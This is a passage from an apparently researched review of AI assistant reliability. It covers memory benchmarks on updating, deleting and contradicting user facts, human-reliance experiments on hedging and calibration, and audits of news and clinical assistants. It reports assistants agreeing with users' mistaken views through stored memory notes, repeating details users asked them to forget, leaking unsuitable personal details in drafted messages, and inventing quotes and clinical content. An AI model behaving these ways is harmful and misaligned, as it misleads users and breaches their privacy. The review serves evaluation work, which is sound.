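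| Memory | LoCoMo (mostly recall) | STALE (outdated facts) | Deletion requests carried out | Corrections carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in the prompt | 94% | 70% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 81% | 48% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 74% | 36% | 19% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89% | 57% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 82% | 56% | 47% | 3.0% |

STALE checks whether the assistant recognises that an old fact no longer holds, rejects a question that assumes the old fact, and acts on the new one. For example, if a user had moved away from Delhi, the question "Which metro line in Delhi should I take to work tomorrow?" would wrongly assume that they still lived there.

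To test deletions and corrections, the researchers asked the assistant each question before and after the request. The assistant got credit only if it knew the fact beforehand, so it could not pass by never having learned it. The correction test is demanding because it also covers facts that depend on the corrected one. If a user corrects her city from Delhi to Mumbai and then asks for her nearest airport, the assistant must name Mumbai's and leave out Delhi's.

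Some of the zeros are due to missing features. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text, and the researchers' connection to Mem0 did not include its delete function. Letta and MilaMem could act on such requests but still failed more than half the time. Each system was tested in only one configuration, so the results are weak evidence about any commercial product. They do show that an assistant can have good recall and still offer almost no control over what it remembers.

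Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemOps*, test the same operations with 2,006 questions. The questions cover facts that a user states, changes or asks the assistant to forget, conclusions drawn from several hints, and sequences of such events. The researchers ask every question twice, once directly after the relevant conversation (about 2,600 tokens) and once with that conversation scattered through unrelated ones (about 61,000 tokens). Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92% right in the short version and 79% in the long one. GLM-4.6 did best in the long version, with 81%.

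They also counted how often a model repeated something the user had asked it to forget. With the long history in the prompt, the seven models did so in 12% to 27% of the cases checked, but gave an outdated value in only 2% to 4%. One likely reason is that an update gives the model a new value to use, whereas a deletion provides no replacement for the value still in the transcript. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since GPT-4.1-mini answered 88% of the short-version questions correctly yet repeated values it had been asked to forget in 27% of the cases checked.

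Accuracy also depends on how much surrounding text a memory store keeps. A message such as "Actually, make that Mumbai" means little without the sentence before it. With GPT-4.1-mini as the model, a system that retrieved whole conversations got 85% right, compared with 80% when the full history was in the prompt. A system that retrieved single turns got 62% right and used outdated values in 14% of cases. Mem0, which stores short extracted facts, got 54% right.

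### Contradictions

A user may also say two things that can't both be true. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a test called BEAM, which has 2,000 questions on 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. The model has to notice that two widely separated statements conflict and reconcile them. Four models, each tested with three kinds of memory, never scored above 5.3% on these contradiction questions at any conversation length. On conversations of a million tokens, the researchers' own memory system scored 26% to 41% on changed facts and 34% to 47% on plain recall. The models, which included GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or are now old, so current ones may well do better.

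*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations that look alike in a list of notes. A fact may have changed, as when the user moves to Mumbai. A later statement may be false, as when a user born in Delhi is later said to have been born in Jaipur. Both statements may be true under different conditions, as when the user drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The researchers invented 12 users with about four years of conversations each, added similar facts about friends and relatives as distractions, and asked about 124 questions per user.

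| System | Changed facts | Falsely contradicted facts | Facts that depend on a condition | Right memory among the top three (changed facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 52% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 78% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 54% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 55% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 20% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 59% |

LangMem was best at adopting new facts and worst at remembering which condition a preference belongs to. Always replacing an older statement with the latest one would produce this pattern, since that works when someone moves but not in the coffee and milk example. The last column shows that retrieving the right memory is often not enough. LangMem retrieved it for 78% of the questions about changed facts but answered only 50% correctly, so for at least 28% of these questions the model had the right memory and still answered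 incorrectly.

A system can also answer correctly when its memory record is flawed. Memobase gave the true value for 42% of the falsely contradicted facts, but when asked whether the history contained a contradiction, it recognised one only 7% of the time. The best system recognised one 25% of the time.

The middle column is open to some doubt. If a user gives two birthplaces, it is often sensible to ask which is right, but the main score counts only the original value as correct. The test also had only about 200 questions of this kind, all about the same 12 invented people. One of the researchers works for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which had the best average. Several of the people who created MemOps work there too.

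### How strict the grading is

Most of these tests use a language model to grade replies, and the grader's instructions affect what counts as remembering. When a fact has changed, LongMemEval's grader accepts a reply that also contains old information "as long as the updated answer is the required answer". This rightly allows "You used to live in Delhi and now live in Mumbai". But it could also let through a reply that mentions both cities without making clear which is current, so the reply would not show where to send a delivery.

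Others are stricter. Goel and colleagues accept only the new answer in their correction test. *MemGuard* (2026) checks the stored notes and requires that the new version replace the old one or mark it as outdated. *SimpleMem* (2026) is more lenient. It graded LongMemEval with instructions to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the correct one, which, taken literally, would allow "Delhi" when the correct answer is "Mumbai".

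Chanhnourack tested a smaller difference in grading instructions. His instructions for changed facts kept LongMemEval's rule about old information but added two sentences on partial answers. He had the same saved answers graded three times under each version, and each time one more answer out of 72 was accepted under the original instructions. That change of wording therefore hardly matters for strong systems. He did not test a rule that rejects any mention of the old fact, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the accepted answers would still pass under one.

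*MoM* (2026) uses a more useful measure, which separates kinds of error by counting how many wrong answers match the old value. An assistant that answers with the old value, "Delhi", has failed to update, while one that says "I don't know" has failed to find anything. A developer would fix these faults in different parts of the system.

### Invented memories

LongMemEval has 30 questions about things the user never said, which test whether an assistant invents an answer. In Chanhnourack's best run, the usual grader, GPT-4o, marked 27 of the replies correct, but a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked only 20 correct. Some of the disputed replies corrected a mistake in the question and then answered the corrected version. With so few questions and so much disagreement between graders, the true rate of invention could be anywhere from modest to serious.

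DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most careful model in the comparison, handling 29 of the 30 cases correctly, but its overall accuracy was 43 points below the top score.

In BEAM, a richer memory improved recall but made models less likely to abstain when they lacked the answer. On million-token conversations, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 31% with ordinary retrieval and 34% with the researchers' system, which adds running notes and the latest exchanges. Its score on questions with no answer in the history fell from 74% to 44%. More material gives a model more to build a plausible answer from. Tests of world knowledge show the same conflict between accuracy and abstention.

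### Effects on facts and on agreement with the user

Memory can also cause errors in answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) define this kind of hallucination as a wrong answer to a factual question that the model answers correctly without the user's history. To see whether such errors spread, they had small language models play students who learn facts from a larger model. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history were 10.5% less accurate on average. The teachers were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the size of the effect on people using current products is unknown.

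Stronger evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones, and generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view. They then asked a model each question with no history, with the conversation in the prompt, and with notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from the conversation. They counted how often an answer that was right without history switched to the user's mistake.

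| GPT-5.2 | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in the prompt | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation in the prompt to 40.2% with Mem0. The main cause seems to be how these products write their notes. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, the product may store only the user's belief. The later model receives the claim without the correction. Mem0's results on moral questions barely changed when the assistant in the original conversation argued back (42%) instead of agreeing (44%). The figure fell to 7% when the user openly accepted the correction.

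The same mechanism can help when the stored belief is right and the model had been wrong. In those cases, the notes led the model to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and about 40% of the time on science questions. The notes lowered GPT-5.2's factual accuracy only slightly, from 88% to about 86%. Users who ask a strong model for facts therefore lose little accuracy, but those who ask about a moral dilemma may get their own opinion back.

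*PersistBench* (2026) supports the finding with a simpler comparison. Five models answered 200 questions with and without stored memories, and sycophancy fell substantially without them. About 30% of the replies produced without memories were still graded as sycophantic, but the grader was shown the memories even when the model was not, and may have seen agreement in some replies where there was none.

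Assistants can also reveal accurate memories to the wrong people. Goel and colleagues had assistants write messages for a user, only some of whose stored details were suitable to share with the recipient. With a memory, the assistants revealed at least one unsuitable detail in 58% to 72% of the tasks. A filter that released sensitive notes only when the task clearly needed them cut MilaMem's rate from 58% to 32%, while the share of helpful messages fell from 75% to 70%.

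### Memory as a form of accuracy

One view is that memory consistency is a kind of accuracy and doesn't need its own category. If a user lives in Mumbai, an assistant that says they live in Delhi has made a factual error, just as if it had named the wrong capital of Australia. LongMemEval measures the share of questions answered correctly, like any other accuracy test. Its results also depend heavily on how capable the reading model is, as one would expect if memory were mostly general ability applied to a personal record.

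Memory errors are often considered serious because only the user can check the answer, and a bad note does harm each time the assistant uses it. She would notice at once if the assistant recommended a plumber in the wrong city, but notes that shape an answer without appearing in it are harder to detect. Asking the assistant what it has stored helps only partly. In 320 trials by Goel and colleagues, where a user asked what the memory held on some topic, the best system scored 84% for a complete and accurate account and the worst 66%. They recommend letting users see and edit the notes directly.

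Deletion is the better argument for a separate category. If a user asks the assistant to forget her old address and it can still recite it, the assistant has failed, but its answer would be marked correct on an accuracy test. The same is true if it includes an accurate medical detail in a letter to her landlord. Recall and updating can reasonably count as accuracy about the user, but deletion and restraint can't, because in those cases the assistant shouldn't give the true answer. A clinic could use a LongMemEval score as a rough guide to whether an assistant will remember a patient's new address, but it would need a deletion test before promising her that the assistant will forget the old one.

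## Experiments with users

A false answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. If an assistant gives a traveller the wrong closing time for a museum, she may doubt it, check the museum's website and still arrive on time. She is misled only if she doesn't suspect the error, doesn't check the answer or checks it badly.

In a literature review summarised by the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey say that researchers often confuse skepticism (recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). Suppose users doubt 50 of 100 false answers, check 30 of those and catch 25. If they use everything they haven't disproved, 75 false answers still affect their decisions. A warning might help with the 50 they never doubted, and a working link to a source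 with the 20 they doubted but didn't check.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on an assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Experimenters need to measure both, because a person who rejects every answer never over-relies but gets no benefit from the assistant.

Experiments usually show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and count how often their final answers match each kind. Some answers would match even if people never saw the AI's, so only the increase in matches is evidence of reliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who saw the AI's yes-or-no answers matched them 81% of the time, compared with 58% for people who never saw them.

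Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants for an answer, showed them the AI's answer, then asked again. This method shows who changed their minds, but it also makes people think before they see the AI's answer, which chatbot users don't have to do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) uses one score to capture both overreliance and underreliance. Participants gain a point for relying on a right answer and lose one for relying on a wrong answer.

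### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge from an answer's wording whether it is right. The 301 participants, recruited in the United States, each saw 40 questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence score.

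The models' scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the standard explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, not far above chance. They also overestimated how often the models were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than others did.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting errors. People ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a short statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The evidence favoured no real difference between the two.

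The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded, then analysed only the cases where its wording matched its internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however, probably because they had no better answer to give when the model sounded unsure. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

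### Stated confidence and the final decision

An AI assistant's stated confidence can improve people's decisions when they have another source of information, such as a web search or what they can see for themselves. The table compares three experiments that measured people's final answers as well as their trust. The second experiment is from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026).

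| Experiment | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: medical questions, AI right on half | No AI | 74.2% right |
| | AI without hedges | 63.9% right |
| | "It's not clear, but..." on half the answers | 67.9% right |
| | "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers | 72.8% right |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: medical questions, AI right on half | AI without confidence scores | 65.7% right |
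| | One score for the whole answer | 61.7% right |
| | A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% right |
| | Shading on uncertain words | 64.8% right |
| Li and colleagues: city photographs, AI right on 70% | AI 80% confident on average | 7.2 points gained |
| | AI 70% confident on average | 11.9 points gained |
| | AI 60% confident on average | 6.5 points gained |

Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and let them use any source. First-person hedges in the AI's answers raised participants' accuracy by about nine points compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

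The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on the hedged answers (75.7%) as on the unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges may therefore have made them warier of the assistant as a whole, which helped because half of its answers were wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

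Li and colleagues ran the cleanest test of calibration, because they kept the AI's accuracy at 70% while changing its average stated confidence. In the first of two experiments, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, they got about 65% right. People with the overconfident AI accepted too much wrong advice, people with the underconfident AI rejected too much right advice, and both groups gained about five points less than people with the well-calibrated AI. Only 26% to 29% of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem.

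A second experiment, with another 126 people, added feedback on practice questions and an explicit warning that the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but their gains hardly changed, at 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one. People warned about overconfidence accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. A developer therefore can't expect a warning to make up for bad confidence scores.

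Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays of a real model's own confidence scores with 192 people, and none improved final accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model's overconfidence and the difficulty of the questions may explain this. Shading uncertain words raised people's rate of agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose for both right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%), so the shading did not help people tell them apart.

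### How people check

People say they check AI answers more often than they do. In the groups that Kim and colleagues showed AI answers, participants clicked a linked source for 31% to 35% of questions, but said they had based their answer partly on those sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of respondents said they check AI output at least some of the time, but many of them may have been counting similarly light checks.

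An assistant can also lead people to skip a check they would otherwise have made. People without AI used their own internet search for an estimated 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. The people without AI were more accurate and faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. A wrong AI answer in this setting therefore does additional harm, because the user might have found the right answer without it.

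A display meant to help people judge an answer can have the same effect. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed people a diagram with a confidence score for each reasoning step, they clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. They also ran their own searches less often, on 25% of questions compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information. The diagram may have felt like a check even though the same model produced both the scores and the answer.

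Checking doesn't guarantee correct answers either. One participant reported carefully verifying the information by web search and being very confident, but got only half the questions right.

### When the assistant's accuracy reaches the user

On short puzzles, an assistant's accuracy strongly affects the user's. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people problems where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, along with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers secretly set the chatbot to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above the unaided group when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong.

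If those effects were the same at every level of accuracy, the chatbot would help on average once it was right more than 37.5% of the time, and at 95% accuracy it would add 23 points. People's own checking helped little. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports, citing an Ars Technica article, that they accepted 73% of the faulty answers and overruled 20%. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* adds that people who enjoy deep thinking rejected wrong answers more often, while people with more trust in technology accepted them more often.

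*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for medical decisions. Between August and October 2024, the researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves as a patient in one of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, and collected 600 responses from each group.

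The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

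The models lost part of their advantage because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The models then gave people too many conditions to choose from, suggesting an average of 2.2 per conversation, of which 34% were right. People listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were right, only slightly better than the models' unsorted suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

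Inconsistent advice made things worse. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

In this trial, a more accurate model did not detectably improve users' choices. Without users, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better or worse than the control group. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few points, but probably not one of 16. Standard tests also predicted users' results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition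 in 61% of cases, far more often than the human participants did.

Professional knowledge doesn't necessarily enable people to benefit from a capable model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned no better about diagnoses with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone.

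The medical scenarios require more communication between the person and the assistant than the puzzles do. A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it and has one answer, which the user can copy. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then choose among several suggestions. Bean and colleagues suggest that an assistant for patients needs a doctor's skill at asking questions, which closed-book accuracy tests don't measure. The three models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with real people could show whether this helps.

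### A wrong answer or no answer

When an assistant guesses instead of abstaining, its users may do the same. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

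In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

Money changed this behaviour only a little. In some groups, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents and declining cost nothing, so answering paid off on average only when a person was more than 50% likely to be right. With a reminder of these stakes before every question, people with access to AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked the AI about 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. People without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. When the AI's answer appeared automatically,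 people declined 1% without stakes and 7% with them.

These results suggest that an assistant that abstains could protect users from their own guesses as well as the assistant's, but the researchers didn't test one. They also made the AI far less accurate than current assistants usually are. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered the questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest.

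In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to right answers, hallucinations and refusals. They asked 599 people in the United States to rate 18 replies to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were split equally between right answers and hallucinations.

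People rated hallucinations as less accurate than right answers but still preferred them to refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, the published figures imply averages of about 3.8 for right answers, 3.0 for hallucinations and 1.4 for refusals. Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 when the assistant refused twice, but had no clear effect when it refused four times. Refusals also didn't make the assistant's other answers seem more accurate.

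Training an assistant on such ratings would encourage guessing, because replacing a refusal with a hallucination would raise satisfaction by about 1.6 points, twice as much as replacing a hallucination with a right answer. By the same ratings, Assistant A from the earlier examples would average 3.5 and Assistant B 3.0, even though B gives far fewer false answers. The participants didn't have to live with the consequences of a false answer, so their ratings are evidence of what people enjoy reading. A patient who later learned that an answer was false might rate it very differently.

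### Which property changed decisions most

In these experiments, the correctness of the AI's answer had the largest effect on users' accuracy, provided that people could pass the question to the AI and use its answer intact. People solving puzzles scored 40 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no confidence scores got 82% of questions right when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of 29 points. If people's habits stayed the same, raising a model's accuracy by ten points would therefore raise its users' accuracy by three or four points.

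Good calibration gained users about five points in the experiment with city photographs, without any change in the AI's accuracy. By the same rough arithmetic, a model would have to become 12 to 19 points more accurate to help them as much. This comparison crosses different tasks and groups of people, so it shows only that calibration can help users a good deal. Steyvers and colleagues found that it helped much less when people knew too little to improve on the model's answer.

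None of these experiments gave people a choice between assistants that differed in accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention. The closest one compared satisfaction ratings but did not measure decisions. To test whether people learn to value an assistant that admits ignorance, an experimenter could let them use versions of both A and B for a week, pay them according to the results of their decisions, and then ask which one they would keep.

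The assistants in several of these experiments were also wrong much more often than current ones. People who see an error in every second answer may become suspicious within a few questions, while people whose assistant has been right for weeks have less reason to check. The results may therefore understate over-reliance on a more accurate assistant. Most participants were paid volunteers who spent less than half an hour on questions that didn't affect their lives. Real patients might check more carefully, or they might be too frightened to check.

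None of these experiments covers memory. Tests of models don't show how often users notice an outdated or supposedly deleted fact, or what they do next. Short experiments are poorly suited to this question because a false memory causes harm over many conversations. Researchers could run a trial for several months with an assistant that sometimes fails to update a harmless fact, such as a favourite cuisine, and count how many suggestions based on the old fact people accept before they correct it.

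## Audits and records of harm

Evidence about assistants in everyday use comes from audits and incident records. In an audit, someone checks a known number of answers and can calculate an error rate. Incident records, such as court rulings and news stories, cover only failures that became known. Nobody knows how many other failures went unreported, so these records can't be used to calculate a rate. They do show how an error harmed the person who relied on it, which few audits measure.

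### News and civic information

One of the largest audits of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists checked 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

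A significant problem of some kind affected 45% of the answers, but only 20% had significant accuracy problems. Sourcing problems, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, affected 31%, and 14% lacked context that a reader needed. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, but on accuracy alone all four assistants were between 18% and 22%. Gemini's poor sourcing explains most of its bad result. The broadcasters had told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for that, and it may have led to more bad citations.

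Outdated facts were among the most common accuracy problems. On bird flu, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded Pope Francis, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in an answer to at least one broadcaster. One Copilot answer also gave the date of Francis's death, so it contained the fact needed to avoid the error. Copilot failed to identify which information was current, much as a memory system does when it keeps using an old address.

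Invented material was easiest to see in quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity attributed statements to the city council and a trade union, but none of the cited articles contained those statements. It also reworded a real quote from the union's leader. Even without improving the model, a developer could prevent most such errors by having the product check every quote against its source page.

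The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters. Yet some questions were much harder than others. For the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A well-calibrated assistant could have answered the World Cup question plainly and given the death toll with a date and a warning that sources differed.

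In the BBC's own part of the audit, refusals fell from 13 in December 2024 to one six months later, yet the share of answers with a significant problem also fell, from 51% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the BBC tested paid versions of three of the assistants the first time and only free versions the second.

Those products are now well over a year old, and newer audits give mixed results. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). But when NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026)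 reports that the chatbots did better than search engines, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse. One possible reason for the difference between the two audits is that a well-known false story often has a published rebuttal that a chatbot can find, while a detailed question about an election may have no single page that answers it.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that they performed worse in Hindi and relied heavily on English-language sources, even for news from elsewhere. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source. An accuracy rate measured in English may therefore overstate accuracy for people who use other languages.

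For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to see how their answers changed. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions.

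Most of the weaknesses Full Fact describes were problems other than fabrication. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Answers were inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

An assistant can have a low hallucination rate and still omit caveats. Suppose a patient in Scotland, where prescriptions are free, asks what a prescription costs and gets the English charge. The figure is real but does not apply to her. The assistant could avoid the error by giving both rules or asking where she lives. If she had already told it, it would only need to remember.

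The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 models on questions about UK public services. The models were generally accurate, but every model's answers varied widely and some were badly wrong. Giving the models sample answers to imitate made their replies shorter and less accurate. For someone asking about a tax or a benefit, an occasional bad answer matters more than the average, and it is harder to suspect when the model is usually right.

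Full Fact also keeps a kind of incident record. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutral questions about a claim just before publishing a fact check on it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not publish how many answers they had checked, so we can't calculate an error rate.

Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken aeroplane window as real, and Grok mistook an old video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for an attack on Tel Aviv. The models that were wrong about the window corrected themselves once the fact check was online. In other cases the models did not correct themselves, and when Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, it wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York. Before anyone has checked a picture, a chatbot has little evidence about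 whether it is real, so it should usually say it can't tell. Doing that more reliably would have prevented more of these errors than better knowledge would have.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used the API instead of the consumer products. Google added that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objection is partly valid, since API and chat-page scores can differ in either direction. But Google ran its test after the fact checks had appeared, so its result doesn't show what users would have read earlier.

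The extent of the harm is uncertain. An answer with a bad citation can still tell a reader something true, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found little evidence that chatbots leave people less informed about politics.

### Medicine

Hospitals have begun to use assistants that summarise patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study by Bodanki and colleagues of one such tool, which is part of Epic's patient record software. The researchers collected 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals and split 671 of them into 40,452 statements. An automatic detector flagged 11.79% of these as hallucinations.

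That is about seven flagged statements in a typical summary of 60. The figure depends on the detector, which the researchers validated on only five summaries, where it agreed with doctors on 286 of 295 statements. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. The rate also doesn't show how many of the false statements could have hurt anyone.

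The tool also drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Medical notes repeat each other, so it may have missed much less than 94% of the useful information, but its summary can't include an allergy that appears only in a note the tool didn't use. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of repeat summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so two doctors looking after the same patient could start from different accounts of the case.

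A study of another hospital tool, which drafts patients' take-home summaries, found fewer hallucinations. Epocrates reports that doctors used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They found missing information in 25% of the drafts, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. According to TechTarget, they rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later decided it posed no risk.

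Evaluators checked 1,469 replies from an assistant that comments on clinicians' notes in primary care in Africa. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports hallucinated content in 50 of them, or 3.4%. Fourteen of these involved a misread abbreviation or drug name. The assistant read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", though it could have asked what the letters meant. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. That level is normal at Nairobi's altitude, so the assistant needed to know more about where it was working to interpret it correctly.

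| What was checked | Invented or false content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Epic tool: 40,452 statements in 671 summaries | 11.79% of statements flagged | Used 5.8% of available notes |
| Discharge tool: 100 drafts | Hallucinations in 2% of drafts, inaccuracies in 20% | 25% of drafts |
| African primary care: 1,469 replies | Hallucinations in 3.4% of replies | 17% of replies did not fully address the patient's problems |

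The table's hallucination rates can't be compared directly. Counted per summary, the Epic tool's rate would probably be close to 100%.

Doctors also leave things out of discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, though the doctors' versions were slightly more complete and the AI's slightly more concise. The hospital had not yet put the tool into routine use, so the result doesn't show what happens when busy doctors rely on it.

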